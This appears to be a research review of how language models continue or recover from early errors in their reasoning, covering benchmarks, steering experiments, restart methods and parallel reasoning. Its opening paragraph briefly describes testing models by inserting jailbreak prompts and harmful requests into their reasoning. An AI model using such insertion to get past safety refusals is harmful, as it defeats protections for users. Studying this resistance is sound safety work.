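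Putting text in the user's message is a poor substitute for inserting it into the model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer harmful requests. When they inserted a harmful request and a jailbreak prompt into the reasoning of the distilled DeepSeek models, the smallest model resisted best, but when they put almost the same text in the user's message, the larger models resisted better. Testing through the user's message can therefore rank the models in the wrong order. Liao and colleagues had a similar problem with LaBoR. Their results for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not follow the pattern of the open-weight models, which they attributed to the format.

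Outsiders can still test whether a closed model finds errors in a solution they show it. Von Recum and colleagues asked several models to locate the first wrong step in solutions to five kinds of puzzle. OpenAI's o3 did best on three of the five. On a bracket-matching task, it scored 88.7% and R1-Qwen-32B scored 42.4%. On multi-step arithmetic, the two scored almost the same, at 91.0% and 89.4%. A model must find an error to correct it, but finding it may not be enough, as with irrelevant passages.

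Wrong calculations in grade-school problems did not reduce the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. But a strong model can solve such short problems from scratch with little computation, so this result may not hold for long solutions.

The newest evidence on a leading closed model comes from agent tasks, in which a model acts through software tools. *SecondChance* (November 2026) measures how often models recover from an error partway through such a task. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with a repair plan. It ran once from each of 75 starting points, so the 16% is about 12 recoveries. All the models together fully recovered in 72 of the 1,437 runs with a plan.

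A model's size and ordinary success rate also did not predict how often it recovered. Two open-weight models of 31 and 35 billion parameters recovered more often with a plan than three others of 70 to 235 billion. Models that corrected the error often still failed to recover fully. In one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors when it had a plan, but never completed a recovery.

These low rates don't mean that GPT-6.1-sol would do as badly in mathematics. An agent's mistake may already have changed a booking or a file, so the agent has to repair the damage as well as finish the task. In a mathematics problem, the model only needs to stop relying on the wrong line.

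No published test appears to measure how often the strongest closed models of 2026 recover from a wrong start in their own mathematical reasoning. They may recover more often than the small open-weight models, since reinforcement learning improved recovery in the controlled experiments and is central to training reasoning models. But AM-Thinking-32B, which had both reinforcement learning and the best ordinary score of the 15 models, is a reason not to assume this. The companies could answer much of the question by running Li and Goyal's test and the wrong-number test on their own models, and they could publish the recovery rates without revealing any of the reasoning.

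## Why a model continues an error it could recognise

A model may build on a wrong step because it can't recognise the error, or it may be able to recognise the error but continue anyway. The first problem calls for a more capable model, and the second for a way to make the model use an ability it already has.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model continues an error it could recognise. Models learn from text in which each line usually follows from the one before. They may treat the text of their own replies differently from a user's message. Their training data also contains few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

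### Errors the model can't recognise

Many failures happen because the model lacks the ability to solve the problem. In more than half of the failed solutions that Subhnil and colleagues examined, the model had little chance of success before it wrote anything. But GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately, so lack of ability can't explain every failure.

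In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the stronger DeepSeek. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. But the gap could simply reflect question difficulty, since a strong model gets the easy questions right and its errors come mostly from hard ones, where it is also less likely to find them. The comparison can't separate these explanations because each model was correcting different errors. A better test would keep the error the same and change something else.

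### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models on the same errors while changing only where the error appears. In one condition, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer or solution, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model has to continue a reply of its own that begins with the same wrong text. A model that reaches the right answer in the first condition can evidently solve the problem, so lack of knowledge can't explain why it fails in the second.

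The benchmark measures the relative loss of accuracy between the two conditions, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when the error is in the user's message and 20 when it is in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A value of zero means that the location makes no difference. (The formula also gives zero to a model that never succeeds in the first condition.)

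The benchmark has three sets of questions. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", contains trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. GSM8K-SC contains grade-school word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error. PRM800K-SC contains harder mathematics problems with errors that a language model made itself. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. The models either had no reasoning mode or had it switched off.

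| Question set | Questions | Average accuracy, error in user's message | Average accuracy, error in model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but models varied widely, especially on the trivial questions. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the wrong answers in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Four of the models also averaged a blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and tasks that involve tracking objects as people swap them.

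Two commercial models that let users supply the start of a reply showed the same effect. Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 answered correctly 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply.

These results show that many models fail to use an ability they have. They don't show that the models recognised the errors in the user's message, because a model can ignore the user's wrong answer and solve the problem from scratch. A model also has to write a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own reply, it may already have given an answer and can stop, as it does in Tsui's example after "The answer is 3." Some of the blind spot on the trivial questions may therefore come from a tendency to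 stop once there is an answer.

Each reply could be up to 1,024 tokens long. Raising the limit to 4,096 on PRM800K-SC barely changed the results for errors in the model's reply, so the shorter limit doesn't explain them.

### Errors the models made themselves

Because most of the benchmark's errors are artificial and none came from the model under test, Tsui also collected errors that three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected in their own solutions and factual answers. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the data. For errors from ProcessBench, one of the two sources, they did so in 6.1–9.9% of cases, or 10.5–12.5% without the two hardest groups of mathematics problems.

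By Tsui's reasoning, the models knew enough to catch at least these shares of the errors. In the other 90% or so, a model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have followed the wrong solution it was shown even though it could have solved the problem alone. Missing knowledge could therefore account for most of the errors these small models left uncorrected. Some of the successes may also be luck, since a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds even if the model never notices the error in the first.

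This is far below GPT-4's 87%, but the tasks were very different. Zhang and colleagues asked a stronger model about one short claim at a time, while Tsui's models had to get past a flawed solution to a whole problem. How much of a model's failure comes from missing knowledge probably depends heavily on how easy its errors are to check.

### Consistency and who is speaking

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of mostly human writing. In that writing, each line of a calculation normally uses the result of the line above, so after a wrong line, the most probable next line often uses the wrong result.

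The benchmark shows that the harm done by wrong text depends on where it appears, which contradicts the simplest form of this explanation. A slightly different version fits the results well. Writers usually continue from what they have just written, while people replying to someone else often disagree. A model that has learned both patterns would continue an error in its own reply and challenge the same error in a user's message.

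Who wrote the text doesn't seem to matter much. On the benchmark, models followed errors in their replies even though they had not made those errors themselves. Li and Goyal likewise found that recovery barely changed in 14 of 15 models when the distracting passages came from another model.

Tsui looked for the effect of the speaker's role inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Tsui recorded these at the last token of each error in both conditions and averaged the difference:

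$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model's reply}} - h_i^{\text{user's message}}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for error $i$, and $d$ is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. The directions from the three question sets were much more similar than chance would explain, so $d$ doesn't just reflect the content of particular errors.

The next step was to put an error in the model's reply and subtract a multiple of $d$ from one layer's activations at the error's last token. This method, called steering, makes the activations more like those for a user's message without changing the text. On GSM8K-SC, subtracting five times $d$ raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4% and Qwen's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length gave 2.8% and 19.2%.

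This is causal evidence that the representation of the speaker's role affects whether these two models correct an error. Steering closed about 47% of the gap between the two conditions for Llama and 59% for Qwen. The direction from GSM8K-SC also worked on PRM800K-SC, though the gains were smaller. Steering too strongly can reduce the gain. On the trivial questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 48.6% at three times $d$ but fell to 27.3% at five times, and the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error.

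Role can't be the whole mechanism. Adding "Wait" after the error also triggers correction, yet it hardly moves the activations along this direction.

The experiments also can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of starting a new turn, as Tsui acknowledges, because both change together. A simple test could separate them by putting the error in an earlier reply by the model, followed by a neutral message from the user and then a new reply. If the model corrected the error as often as it corrects one in a user's message, the new turn would matter more than the role.

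### Too few corrections in the training data

After learning from general text, most models train on example answers. People usually write and prefer polished answers, so these examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted how often seven correction words and phrases, including "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", appeared in eight public training sets. In the five sets for non-reasoning models, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two large sets made from the output of reasoning models, the median examples had 30 and 170.

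The counts are suggestive, but Tsui doesn't adjust them for length, and the long solutions of reasoning models have more room for such words. "But" and "However" also have many uses besides correction. s1K-1.1, a small training set for reasoning models, doesn't fit the pattern because its median is also zero.

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with two passes over 5,306 examples from one of the two sets rich in corrections. The average blind spot fell from 89.6% to 21.6%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model can't have improved mainly by learning more mathematics.

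| Question set | Error in user's message, before → after | Error in model's reply, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

The blind spot is a ratio, so part of its drop on the first two sets comes from lower accuracy when the error is in the user's message. But accuracy when the error is in the model's reply rose by at least 21 points on every set, so most of the improvement is real.

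The experiment shows that this kind of training reduces the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of corrections caused the blind spot, because the examples also teach a model to write more and to consider alternatives. Tsui tried to isolate the effect of the corrections by training on the same data with most of them removed, and concludes that they account for a large share of the improvement. The remaining text still contained some similar behavior, such as ruling out wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

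In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a limit to the training-data explanation. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the examples contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers trained the models to notice and correct the planted errors, but not to write them.

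The models learned to catch planted errors but often missed natural ones, which came from a copy of the same model trained without errors. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct one, it wrote the same wrong step again. Training with errors improved multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points in all three models and Sudoku accuracy by about 10 points in two of them.

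The planted errors were fairly realistic. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 of them for each natural multiplication error, at least 95% of the natural errors had an exact match among them. The difference between the two kinds probably lies in where they occur. A natural error appears where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and a check that relies on the same calculation is likely to go wrong too. In that case, the missing-knowledge explanation applies even to a model that has seen thousands of corrections. This is more surprising in Sudoku, where checking a move against the rules is easier than finding one.

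Tsui's fine-tuning result covers only inserted errors, so we don't know how far it applies to Llama's own errors. The models in the Sudoku experiment were also very small, and larger ones may generalise better.

### A formal account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot mathematically. They assume that a model carries a hidden state $h_t$ from each token to the next and updates it by addition:

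$$h_t = h_{t-1} + f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens and $f_\theta$ is a smooth function that the model has learned. An error slightly disturbs the state. Each later step multiplies the disturbance by a matrix $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$, and the product of these matrices over $T$ steps, $F_T$, gives its total effect. They also assume that no single step can amplify a disturbance without limit and that $F_T$ has one dominant direction of growth.

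Petrova and Vejsiu conclude that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$, where $\rho$ is the spectral radius of $F_T$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The influence of the model's own errors then doesn't fade. If the state were a single number, $F_T$ would be a number too, and the disturbance would grow by 30% with $F_T = 1.3$ and shrink by 20% with $F_T = 0.8$.

They also derive a condition for when a correction word such as "Wait" works. Let $\kappa$ be the size of the change the word makes to the state, as a share of that change plus the state's own size. The word triggers correction if

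$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the threshold is about 0.11. According to a further result, reinforcement learning can teach correction only if training the model to fix errors doesn't interfere too strongly with training it to find them, and error-free examples can't teach correction at all.

The reported measurements fit the first claim. Two ordinary models have estimated $\rho$ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, while two reasoning models have estimated values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. This is only a correlation across four models, and any other property that differs between ordinary and reasoning models would fit the data about as well.

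The derivation has more serious problems. Its equation doesn't describe how a transformer works, the design behind nearly all current language models. In a transformer, the additive update runs from layer to layer within one token, and information reaches the next token through attention to earlier tokens and through the token the model has just written. The proof also treats an error in the user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's reply as a disturbance to the hidden state. Both are fixed text in Tsui's benchmark, so the proof assumes the difference it is meant to explain. Even if an error's influence grows, it doesn't follow that the model can't detect it, since a larger disturbance might be easier to detect.

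The condition for correction words is inconsistent with the rest of the account. The blind spot is supposed to exist when $\rho \ge 1$, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so practically any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the success of "Wait" using $\rho = 0.95$, a value at which, by their first result, there is no blind spot to remove. Their proof also derives an inequality with $\kappa$ below the threshold, but they state the result with $\kappa$ above it. The account is best treated as a conjecture that errors persist when their influence doesn't fade.

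### Error detection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models have a small blind spot or none. One distilled DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.9% on GSM8K-SC when the error was in the user's message and 91.6% when the error was in its own reply, a blind spot of −3%. Most tunnel-vision experiments test reasoning models, so the blind spot can't be the main reason those models fail.

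Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that these models can also recover without any visible correction. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with an arithmetic error, placed that opening at the start of a model's chain of thought, and let the model finish. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening gave 3 + 4 as 6, and the model's chain of thought ended with her earning $20. But in its final answer, the model wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18.

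This happened in 55% to 78% of grade-school problems with three distilled DeepSeek models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of problems. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7% of problems and only in the final answer in another 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues attribute these silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. They tested two other explanations. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they made new problems with different numbers and names, and the DeepSeek models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of them. To check whether the models ignored the chain of thought and started again, they removed the question before the final answer. Silent recovery fell but still occurred in 41% to 67% of cases.

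The second check is inconclusive because the chain of thought still contains the numbers needed to redo the sum. When a model writes its final answer, it may calculate 3 + 4 again and get 7 without detecting that the earlier line was wrong. Ending the chain of thought right after the error made silent recovery at least as common, which also fits this simpler explanation.

The steering results are better evidence that something inside the models controls recovery. Phan and colleagues computed a "critique vector", the average difference in activations between final answers that followed a silent recovery and those that followed correct reasoning. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made models slightly better at finding errors in solutions by others. Using the embedding of the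 word "wrong" instead had no consistent effect.

Silent recovery is much rarer when the errors are the models' own. Among the grade-school solutions whose chain of thought ended in a wrong answer, the four models gave a correct final answer in about 5% to 11%, far below the rate for inserted errors. Phan and colleagues report a lower figure, 1.9% or less, because they count recoveries as a share of all solutions, most of which had no error to recover from. The critique vector also helps little on unaltered problems. On AIME 2024, adding it made no difference to two models and gave the other two one more correct answer each out of 30.

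Some researchers think models detect their own errors internally but can't act on them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a solution would fail. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that used only the first step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the text of that step. When asked, the model rated its confidence in its wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5 on average, almost as high as for its correct ones.

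Yuan and colleagues then tried to fix the errors using this signal. Steering against it raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Retrying the solutions the probe flagged brought no overall gain, and copying activations from correct solutions into new ones often made accuracy much worse. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it predicts failure but doesn't control it. These interventions can't rule out a causal signal elsewhere in the activations, since the features that best predict failure may not be the ones the model uses.

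The signal may also reflect the problem's difficulty more than any awareness of an error. Bulut found that a probe's early predictions were no better than chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. But in several ordinary models, Yuan and colleagues found higher error scores for wrong attempts than for correct ones at the same problem. In their one reasoning model, correct attempts had slightly higher error scores, but the comparison covered only 14 problems and the difference was not statistically significant.

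Subhnil and colleagues found that activations predicted wrong answers only slightly better than the text did in two other reasoning models, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe also did badly on the failures most like tunnel vision. It rated 81% of the solutions that became unrecoverable partway through as probably correct, compared with 47% of those that another attempt could still have saved. A probe trained with a different method rated the unrecoverable solutions as correct less often than the others, so the pattern may come from the probe and not from the model.

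The causal evidence comes almost entirely from errors that researchers inserted. It supports the role and training-data explanations for ordinary models, and the view that reasoning models have some internal control over recovery. No experiment has yet isolated the effect of a model's habit of continuing text consistently. The evidence for missing knowledge is mostly correlational, but that explanation best fits the low rates at which models recover from their own errors.

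## Prompts to reconsider, restarts and parallel attempts

A model that has started badly may still reach the right answer if something interrupts it. The simplest interruption is a word or two that prompts it to reconsider. A more drastic one deletes the error and everything after it, then has the model continue from there. Running several attempts in parallel removes the need to interrupt, because the answer no longer depends on a single opening. All of these methods are meant to limit the effect of early errors, not to prevent them.

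### Adding a word to prompt a second look

Reasoning models often write "Wait" just before they correct themselves, so several researchers have tried adding it to models' replies. Tsui tested this on Self-Correction Bench with 14 models, none of them in a reasoning mode, by adding "Wait" after the errors in their replies. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, where the blind spot is the relative loss of accuracy when an error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

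| Position of the error and cue | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply, no cue | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Model's reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message, no cue | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

On this benchmark, adding the cue "Wait" improved scores nearly as much as using a reasoning mode. Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% over the three question sets without a cue, 86.8% with "Wait" and 84.3% with its reasoning mode on. Among the six pairs Tsui compared, the reasoning version had a clear advantage over "Wait" only for Qwen3-32B, which scored 89.4% with reasoning and 79.3% with "Wait".

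Part of the gain on the trivial questions probably comes from keeping the model writing, since a reply can hardly end after "Wait" as it could after "The answer is 3". Every item on the benchmark contains an error, so a cue that made a model change any answer, right or wrong, would score well. The results therefore can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct solution.

Cues to reconsider have helped reasoning models much less. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the unhelpful thoughts they had inserted into distilled DeepSeek models. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points after incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points after the other kinds. Even with the cue, accuracy after incorrect and misdirecting thoughts was at most about half the models' accuracy with no inserted thought. A general instruction to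 spot and correct mistakes, added to the original instructions, changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

Sun and colleagues added "wait" and "however" after the first 15% of models' own failed responses. The largest recovery of accuracy was 9.2%, although these openings had lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points.

The results differ so much partly because the researchers measured them differently. Tsui's 89.3% is a share of the blind spot, and a model can have no blind spot and still get many questions wrong. With the cue, the models still failed about half of the PRM800K-SC problems. But accuracy rose by 30 to 61 points, far more than Sun and colleagues found, so the choice of measure can't explain most of the difference.

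The type of model seems to matter more. Reasoning models already check themselves often and write these words without help, so one more "wait" adds little. After an error in a grade-school problem, QwQ-32B began 72.5% of its continuations with "Wait". The 70-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues examined re-evaluated something in 29 of its 30 failures, but not the thing that was wrong.

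The cue's position relative to the error probably matters too. Tsui put it directly after a wrong answer or solution. Sun and colleagues put it after the first 15% of the tokens, which could be hundreds of tokens after the mistake. "Wait" doesn't specify what to reconsider, and a model that checks only its last few lines may miss an earlier mistake.

This would also explain why Yang and colleagues saw the largest gains after thoughts that ended in a wrong answer. But full-length irrelevant thoughts also end in an answer, and the cue helped little after those, so the explanation is incomplete.

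Von Recum and colleagues found almost the opposite: adding "Wait" helped a lot after an early change of topic and hardly at all after a wrong step. Their models already recovered from nearly every wrong step, so there was little left to improve. After a change of topic, these models could also return to some of their own correct work on the real question, while the models in the other study had only the irrelevant text.

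### Cutting back to before the error

A prompt to reconsider leaves the wrong text in place, so it continues to influence every later token. The alternative is to delete the text from the error onwards, which requires finding the error first.

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find thinking traps. They define a thinking trap as the earliest wrong assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that severely restricts the reasoning after it. Minor arithmetic slips don't count.

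To label the traps, the researchers collected 6,000 solutions from four models, ranging from 4 to 120 billion parameters, that each attempted 1,500 problems at least one of them had failed. They split each solution at its paragraph breaks and gave the numbered segments, along with the correct answer, to another language model, GLM-4.7. This judge identified the segment containing the trap, decided whether the solution later escaped from it, and listed segments in which the model had questioned or checked the wrong assumption without fixing it. Two people reviewed 100 of the labels, with 93% agreement.

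The judge found a trap in 89% of a sample of 484 failed solutions. The share ranged from 80% for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 93% for the smallest, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The first fifth of the text contained 44.4% of the traps.

The 89% is less striking than it looks, because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a mistake, and the judge knew the right answer and had instructions to look for one decisive mistake. The figure mostly shows that such a judge can nearly always find a mistake to blame. It doesn't show how often such a mistake leads to failure, because it leaves out solutions in which the model made one and corrected it.

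The study's training data contain many of these repairs. For 200 of the problems, exactly three of the four models found the correct answer, so each problem had one wrong solution. Of the solutions to these problems that remained after filtering, 313 had a labelled trap. At most 200 of those can have been wrong, so at least 113, more than a third, ended with the correct answer.

The true number is higher, because Chen and colleagues had already removed 406 solutions from the whole data set for ending correctly even though the judge had marked them as trapped with no escape. However, these 200 problems were the easiest in the set, so repairs were probably rarer on the others.

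Continuations recovered from early traps more often than from late ones. Chen and colleagues sampled 36 continuations from each solution, mostly from points where the model had questioned or checked its work after the trap. About 16% to 20% of the continuations succeeded when the trap was in the first fifth of the text, compared with 10% to 11% when it was in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early error leaves more room to recover. Continuations that started later also had fewer tokens left, because they shared a 32,000-token limit with the prefix.

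#### Restarting from before the trap

To find the best place to restart, the researchers compared three kinds of cut. The first removed the trap and everything after it. The second kept the trap and was made at one of the model's later attempts to question or check its work. The third was made at a random position.

| Model | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later check | Random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
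| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the trap more than doubled the success rate for GPT-OSS-20B, which supports the idea that the wrong text does harm. But part of the difference could appear even if the labels were meaningless. A cut before the trap always comes earlier than a cut at a later check, and failed solutions have a higher average chance of success at earlier points. A fairer control would cut other failed solutions at the same distances from the start, regardless of their content.

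For each of the three models, more than four in five restarts failed, even with the trap removed. The problems were hard, and a model that made a wrong assumption once may well make it again. The comparison also didn't include attempts from scratch, so we can't tell whether keeping the text before the trap helped.

The full method is called Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B reads a solution and predicts where the trap is and how likely the model is to recover without help. If the predicted chance of recovery is at least 60%, the method leaves the solution alone. Between 10% and 60%, it restarts from before the trap with the usual settings. At 10% or below, it restarts with a higher temperature or adds a few sentences telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch.

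In one geometry problem, the model assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle. The method cut off the solution just before that assumption, and the new continuation reached the correct answer without it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four mathematics contests and GPQA Diamond, with four solutions per question. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | With restarts | Change | Extra tokens |
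|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 50.6% | +1.7 | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% | +4.6 | 29.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 68.5% | +1.5 | 39.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 79.2% | −1.4 | 20.1% |

Only the gain for the 8-billion-parameter model is large. With about 30 problems in each contest and four solutions to each, chance could easily produce the other three differences. The largest model did not benefit, and Chen and colleagues suggest that its partial solutions were often nearly right, so that cutting them threw away useful work. The comparison also gives restarts an advantage, because both methods produced four final solutions per question but restarts used 31.2% more tokens overall.

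Choosing whether to restart a solution affected accuracy more than choosing where to cut it. When the method restarted GPT-OSS-20B at every trap it detected, average accuracy on four of the tests was 69.1%, below the 71.5% from ordinary sampling. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when the method used the predicted chance of recovery to decide whether to restart. Cutting at the 75% mark regardless of content gave 73.1%, so locating the trap added less than a percentage point for this model.

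The predictions may also depend heavily on problem difficulty. The diagnostic model detected traps fairly well from the first 20% of a solution, with an AUROC above 0.7. But in the training data, the share of solutions with a trap rose from 53% on the easiest problems to 100% on the hardest, so a model that only recognised hard problems would also score well.

### A new turn at a learned position

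UPTURN, a method from Jeon and colleagues, combines cutting a solution short with a prompt. They looked for a cutting point before accuracy fell because their curve for AIME 2026 showed a sharp drop partway through failed solutions. During training, the method tries eight cuts at paragraph breaks in a failed solution and samples eight continuations from each. It then trains a very small network, with about 130,000 parameters, to favor the cuts whose continuations succeed most often, so nobody has to label the errors.

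When the method is in use, another small network flags solutions that are probably wrong. The method cuts each flagged solution once, adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." and has the model write a new reply. The text before the cut stays in the conversation as the model's earlier reply. Across four reasoning models and six mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%.

The new user message was essential. A request for a different approach helped a great deal when sent as a new user message, and even an empty message helped. The researchers also inserted the same request, "Wait", "Hmm" and even the word "turtle" into the model's own text, but none of these reliably did better than letting the model continue from the cut. Training a separate network to choose where to insert text still produced smaller gains than a new user message in every model.

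In one example, the model had to find the side length of a hexagon, which is 80. The method cut off a failed solution after 17% of its text and had the model continue from there. With nothing added, the model kept rechecking the same ideas. It did much the same when "Resolve this concisely." was added to its own text. When those words were in a user message instead, it started over and found the correct answer.

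Tsui's experiments left open whether models correct errors in a user's message because someone else wrote them or because the models get to start a new reply. Here the text before the cut stays in the model's own earlier reply, and a new turn still helps. This suggests that starting a new reply matters in itself, at least in these reasoning models.

This test has two problems, though. The method is meant to cut the reasoning off before it goes wrong, so the remaining text may contain no error to correct. The new turn also ends the old chain of thought, and the DeepSeek model's new reply began with an empty one, so the model went straight to writing its solution.

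#### The effect of the token limit

A limit of 8,192 tokens per solution probably explains much of the improvement. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's ordinary attempts averaged about 7,670 tokens, so most of them must have reached the limit or come close. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 5.8% of AIME 2024 under this limit, while Chen and colleagues measured 75.0% for the same model. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the limit often cut off its solutions. A request to be concise helps such a model finish within the limit, even if its reasoning contains no error.

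With a token limit about three times as long, the advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models and fell to 7 points for the DeepSeek model. Jeon and colleagues had trained the network that chooses the cuts only at the shortest limit, and retraining it at longer limits might preserve some of the gain. For now, the method looks most useful under short token limits.

Jeon and colleagues compared the average accuracy of 16 solutions, each with at most one correction, with that of 32 ordinary ones. The extra 16 attempts don't favor the ordinary method, because average accuracy doesn't rise with the number of attempts. In a better comparison, they used the flagging network to choose the most promising solution to each question. The chosen answer was correct 52.0% of the time with 32 ordinary attempts and 63.0% with 16 that allowed a correction.

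That 11-point advantage is smaller than the headline gain, but the method also saved tokens. With it, Qwen3-4B wrote about 157,000 tokens per question on AIME 2024, compared with 246,000 for the 32 ordinary attempts. The method saved only 15% of the time, because choosing the cuts and reading the retained text also take time.

### Several attempts at once

If a bad start is partly due to chance, the obvious remedy is to start more than once. In majority voting, a model attempts the question several times independently, and the most common answer is used as the final answer.

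Voting over many attempts corrects errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that most attempts share. Suppose a model solves a question in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. One attempt will usually fail, but a vote over many will nearly always succeed. If half of the attempts instead misread the question in the same way and give the same wrong answer, adding more attempts makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

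Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which suits competition mathematics better than proofs or essays.

#### Merging separate paths

Wen and colleagues designed ParaThinker to replace the vote with a merging step. The model writes several chains of thought, or paths, at the same time. Each begins with its own special token, which the model has been trained to associate with a distinct line of reasoning. While writing one path, the model cannot read the others, so a bad opening can affect only its own path. The model then reads all the paths together and writes a final answer, using a learned marker on each path to tell which path a token came from.

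The researchers trained versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 6,200 problems, each with six solutions by stronger models. To check whether the extra training data alone explained the results, they fine-tuned the smaller model on the same solutions one at a time, and its accuracy did not improve.

The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. In each row, the three methods have the same total token limit. Voting and ParaThinker divide that limit into paths of 16,000 tokens each.

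| Model size | Total limit | One long solution | Majority vote | ParaThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32,000 (2 paths) | 50.9% | 49.3% | 54.9% |
| 1.5B | 64,000 (4 paths) | 50.5% | 55.4% | 59.9% |
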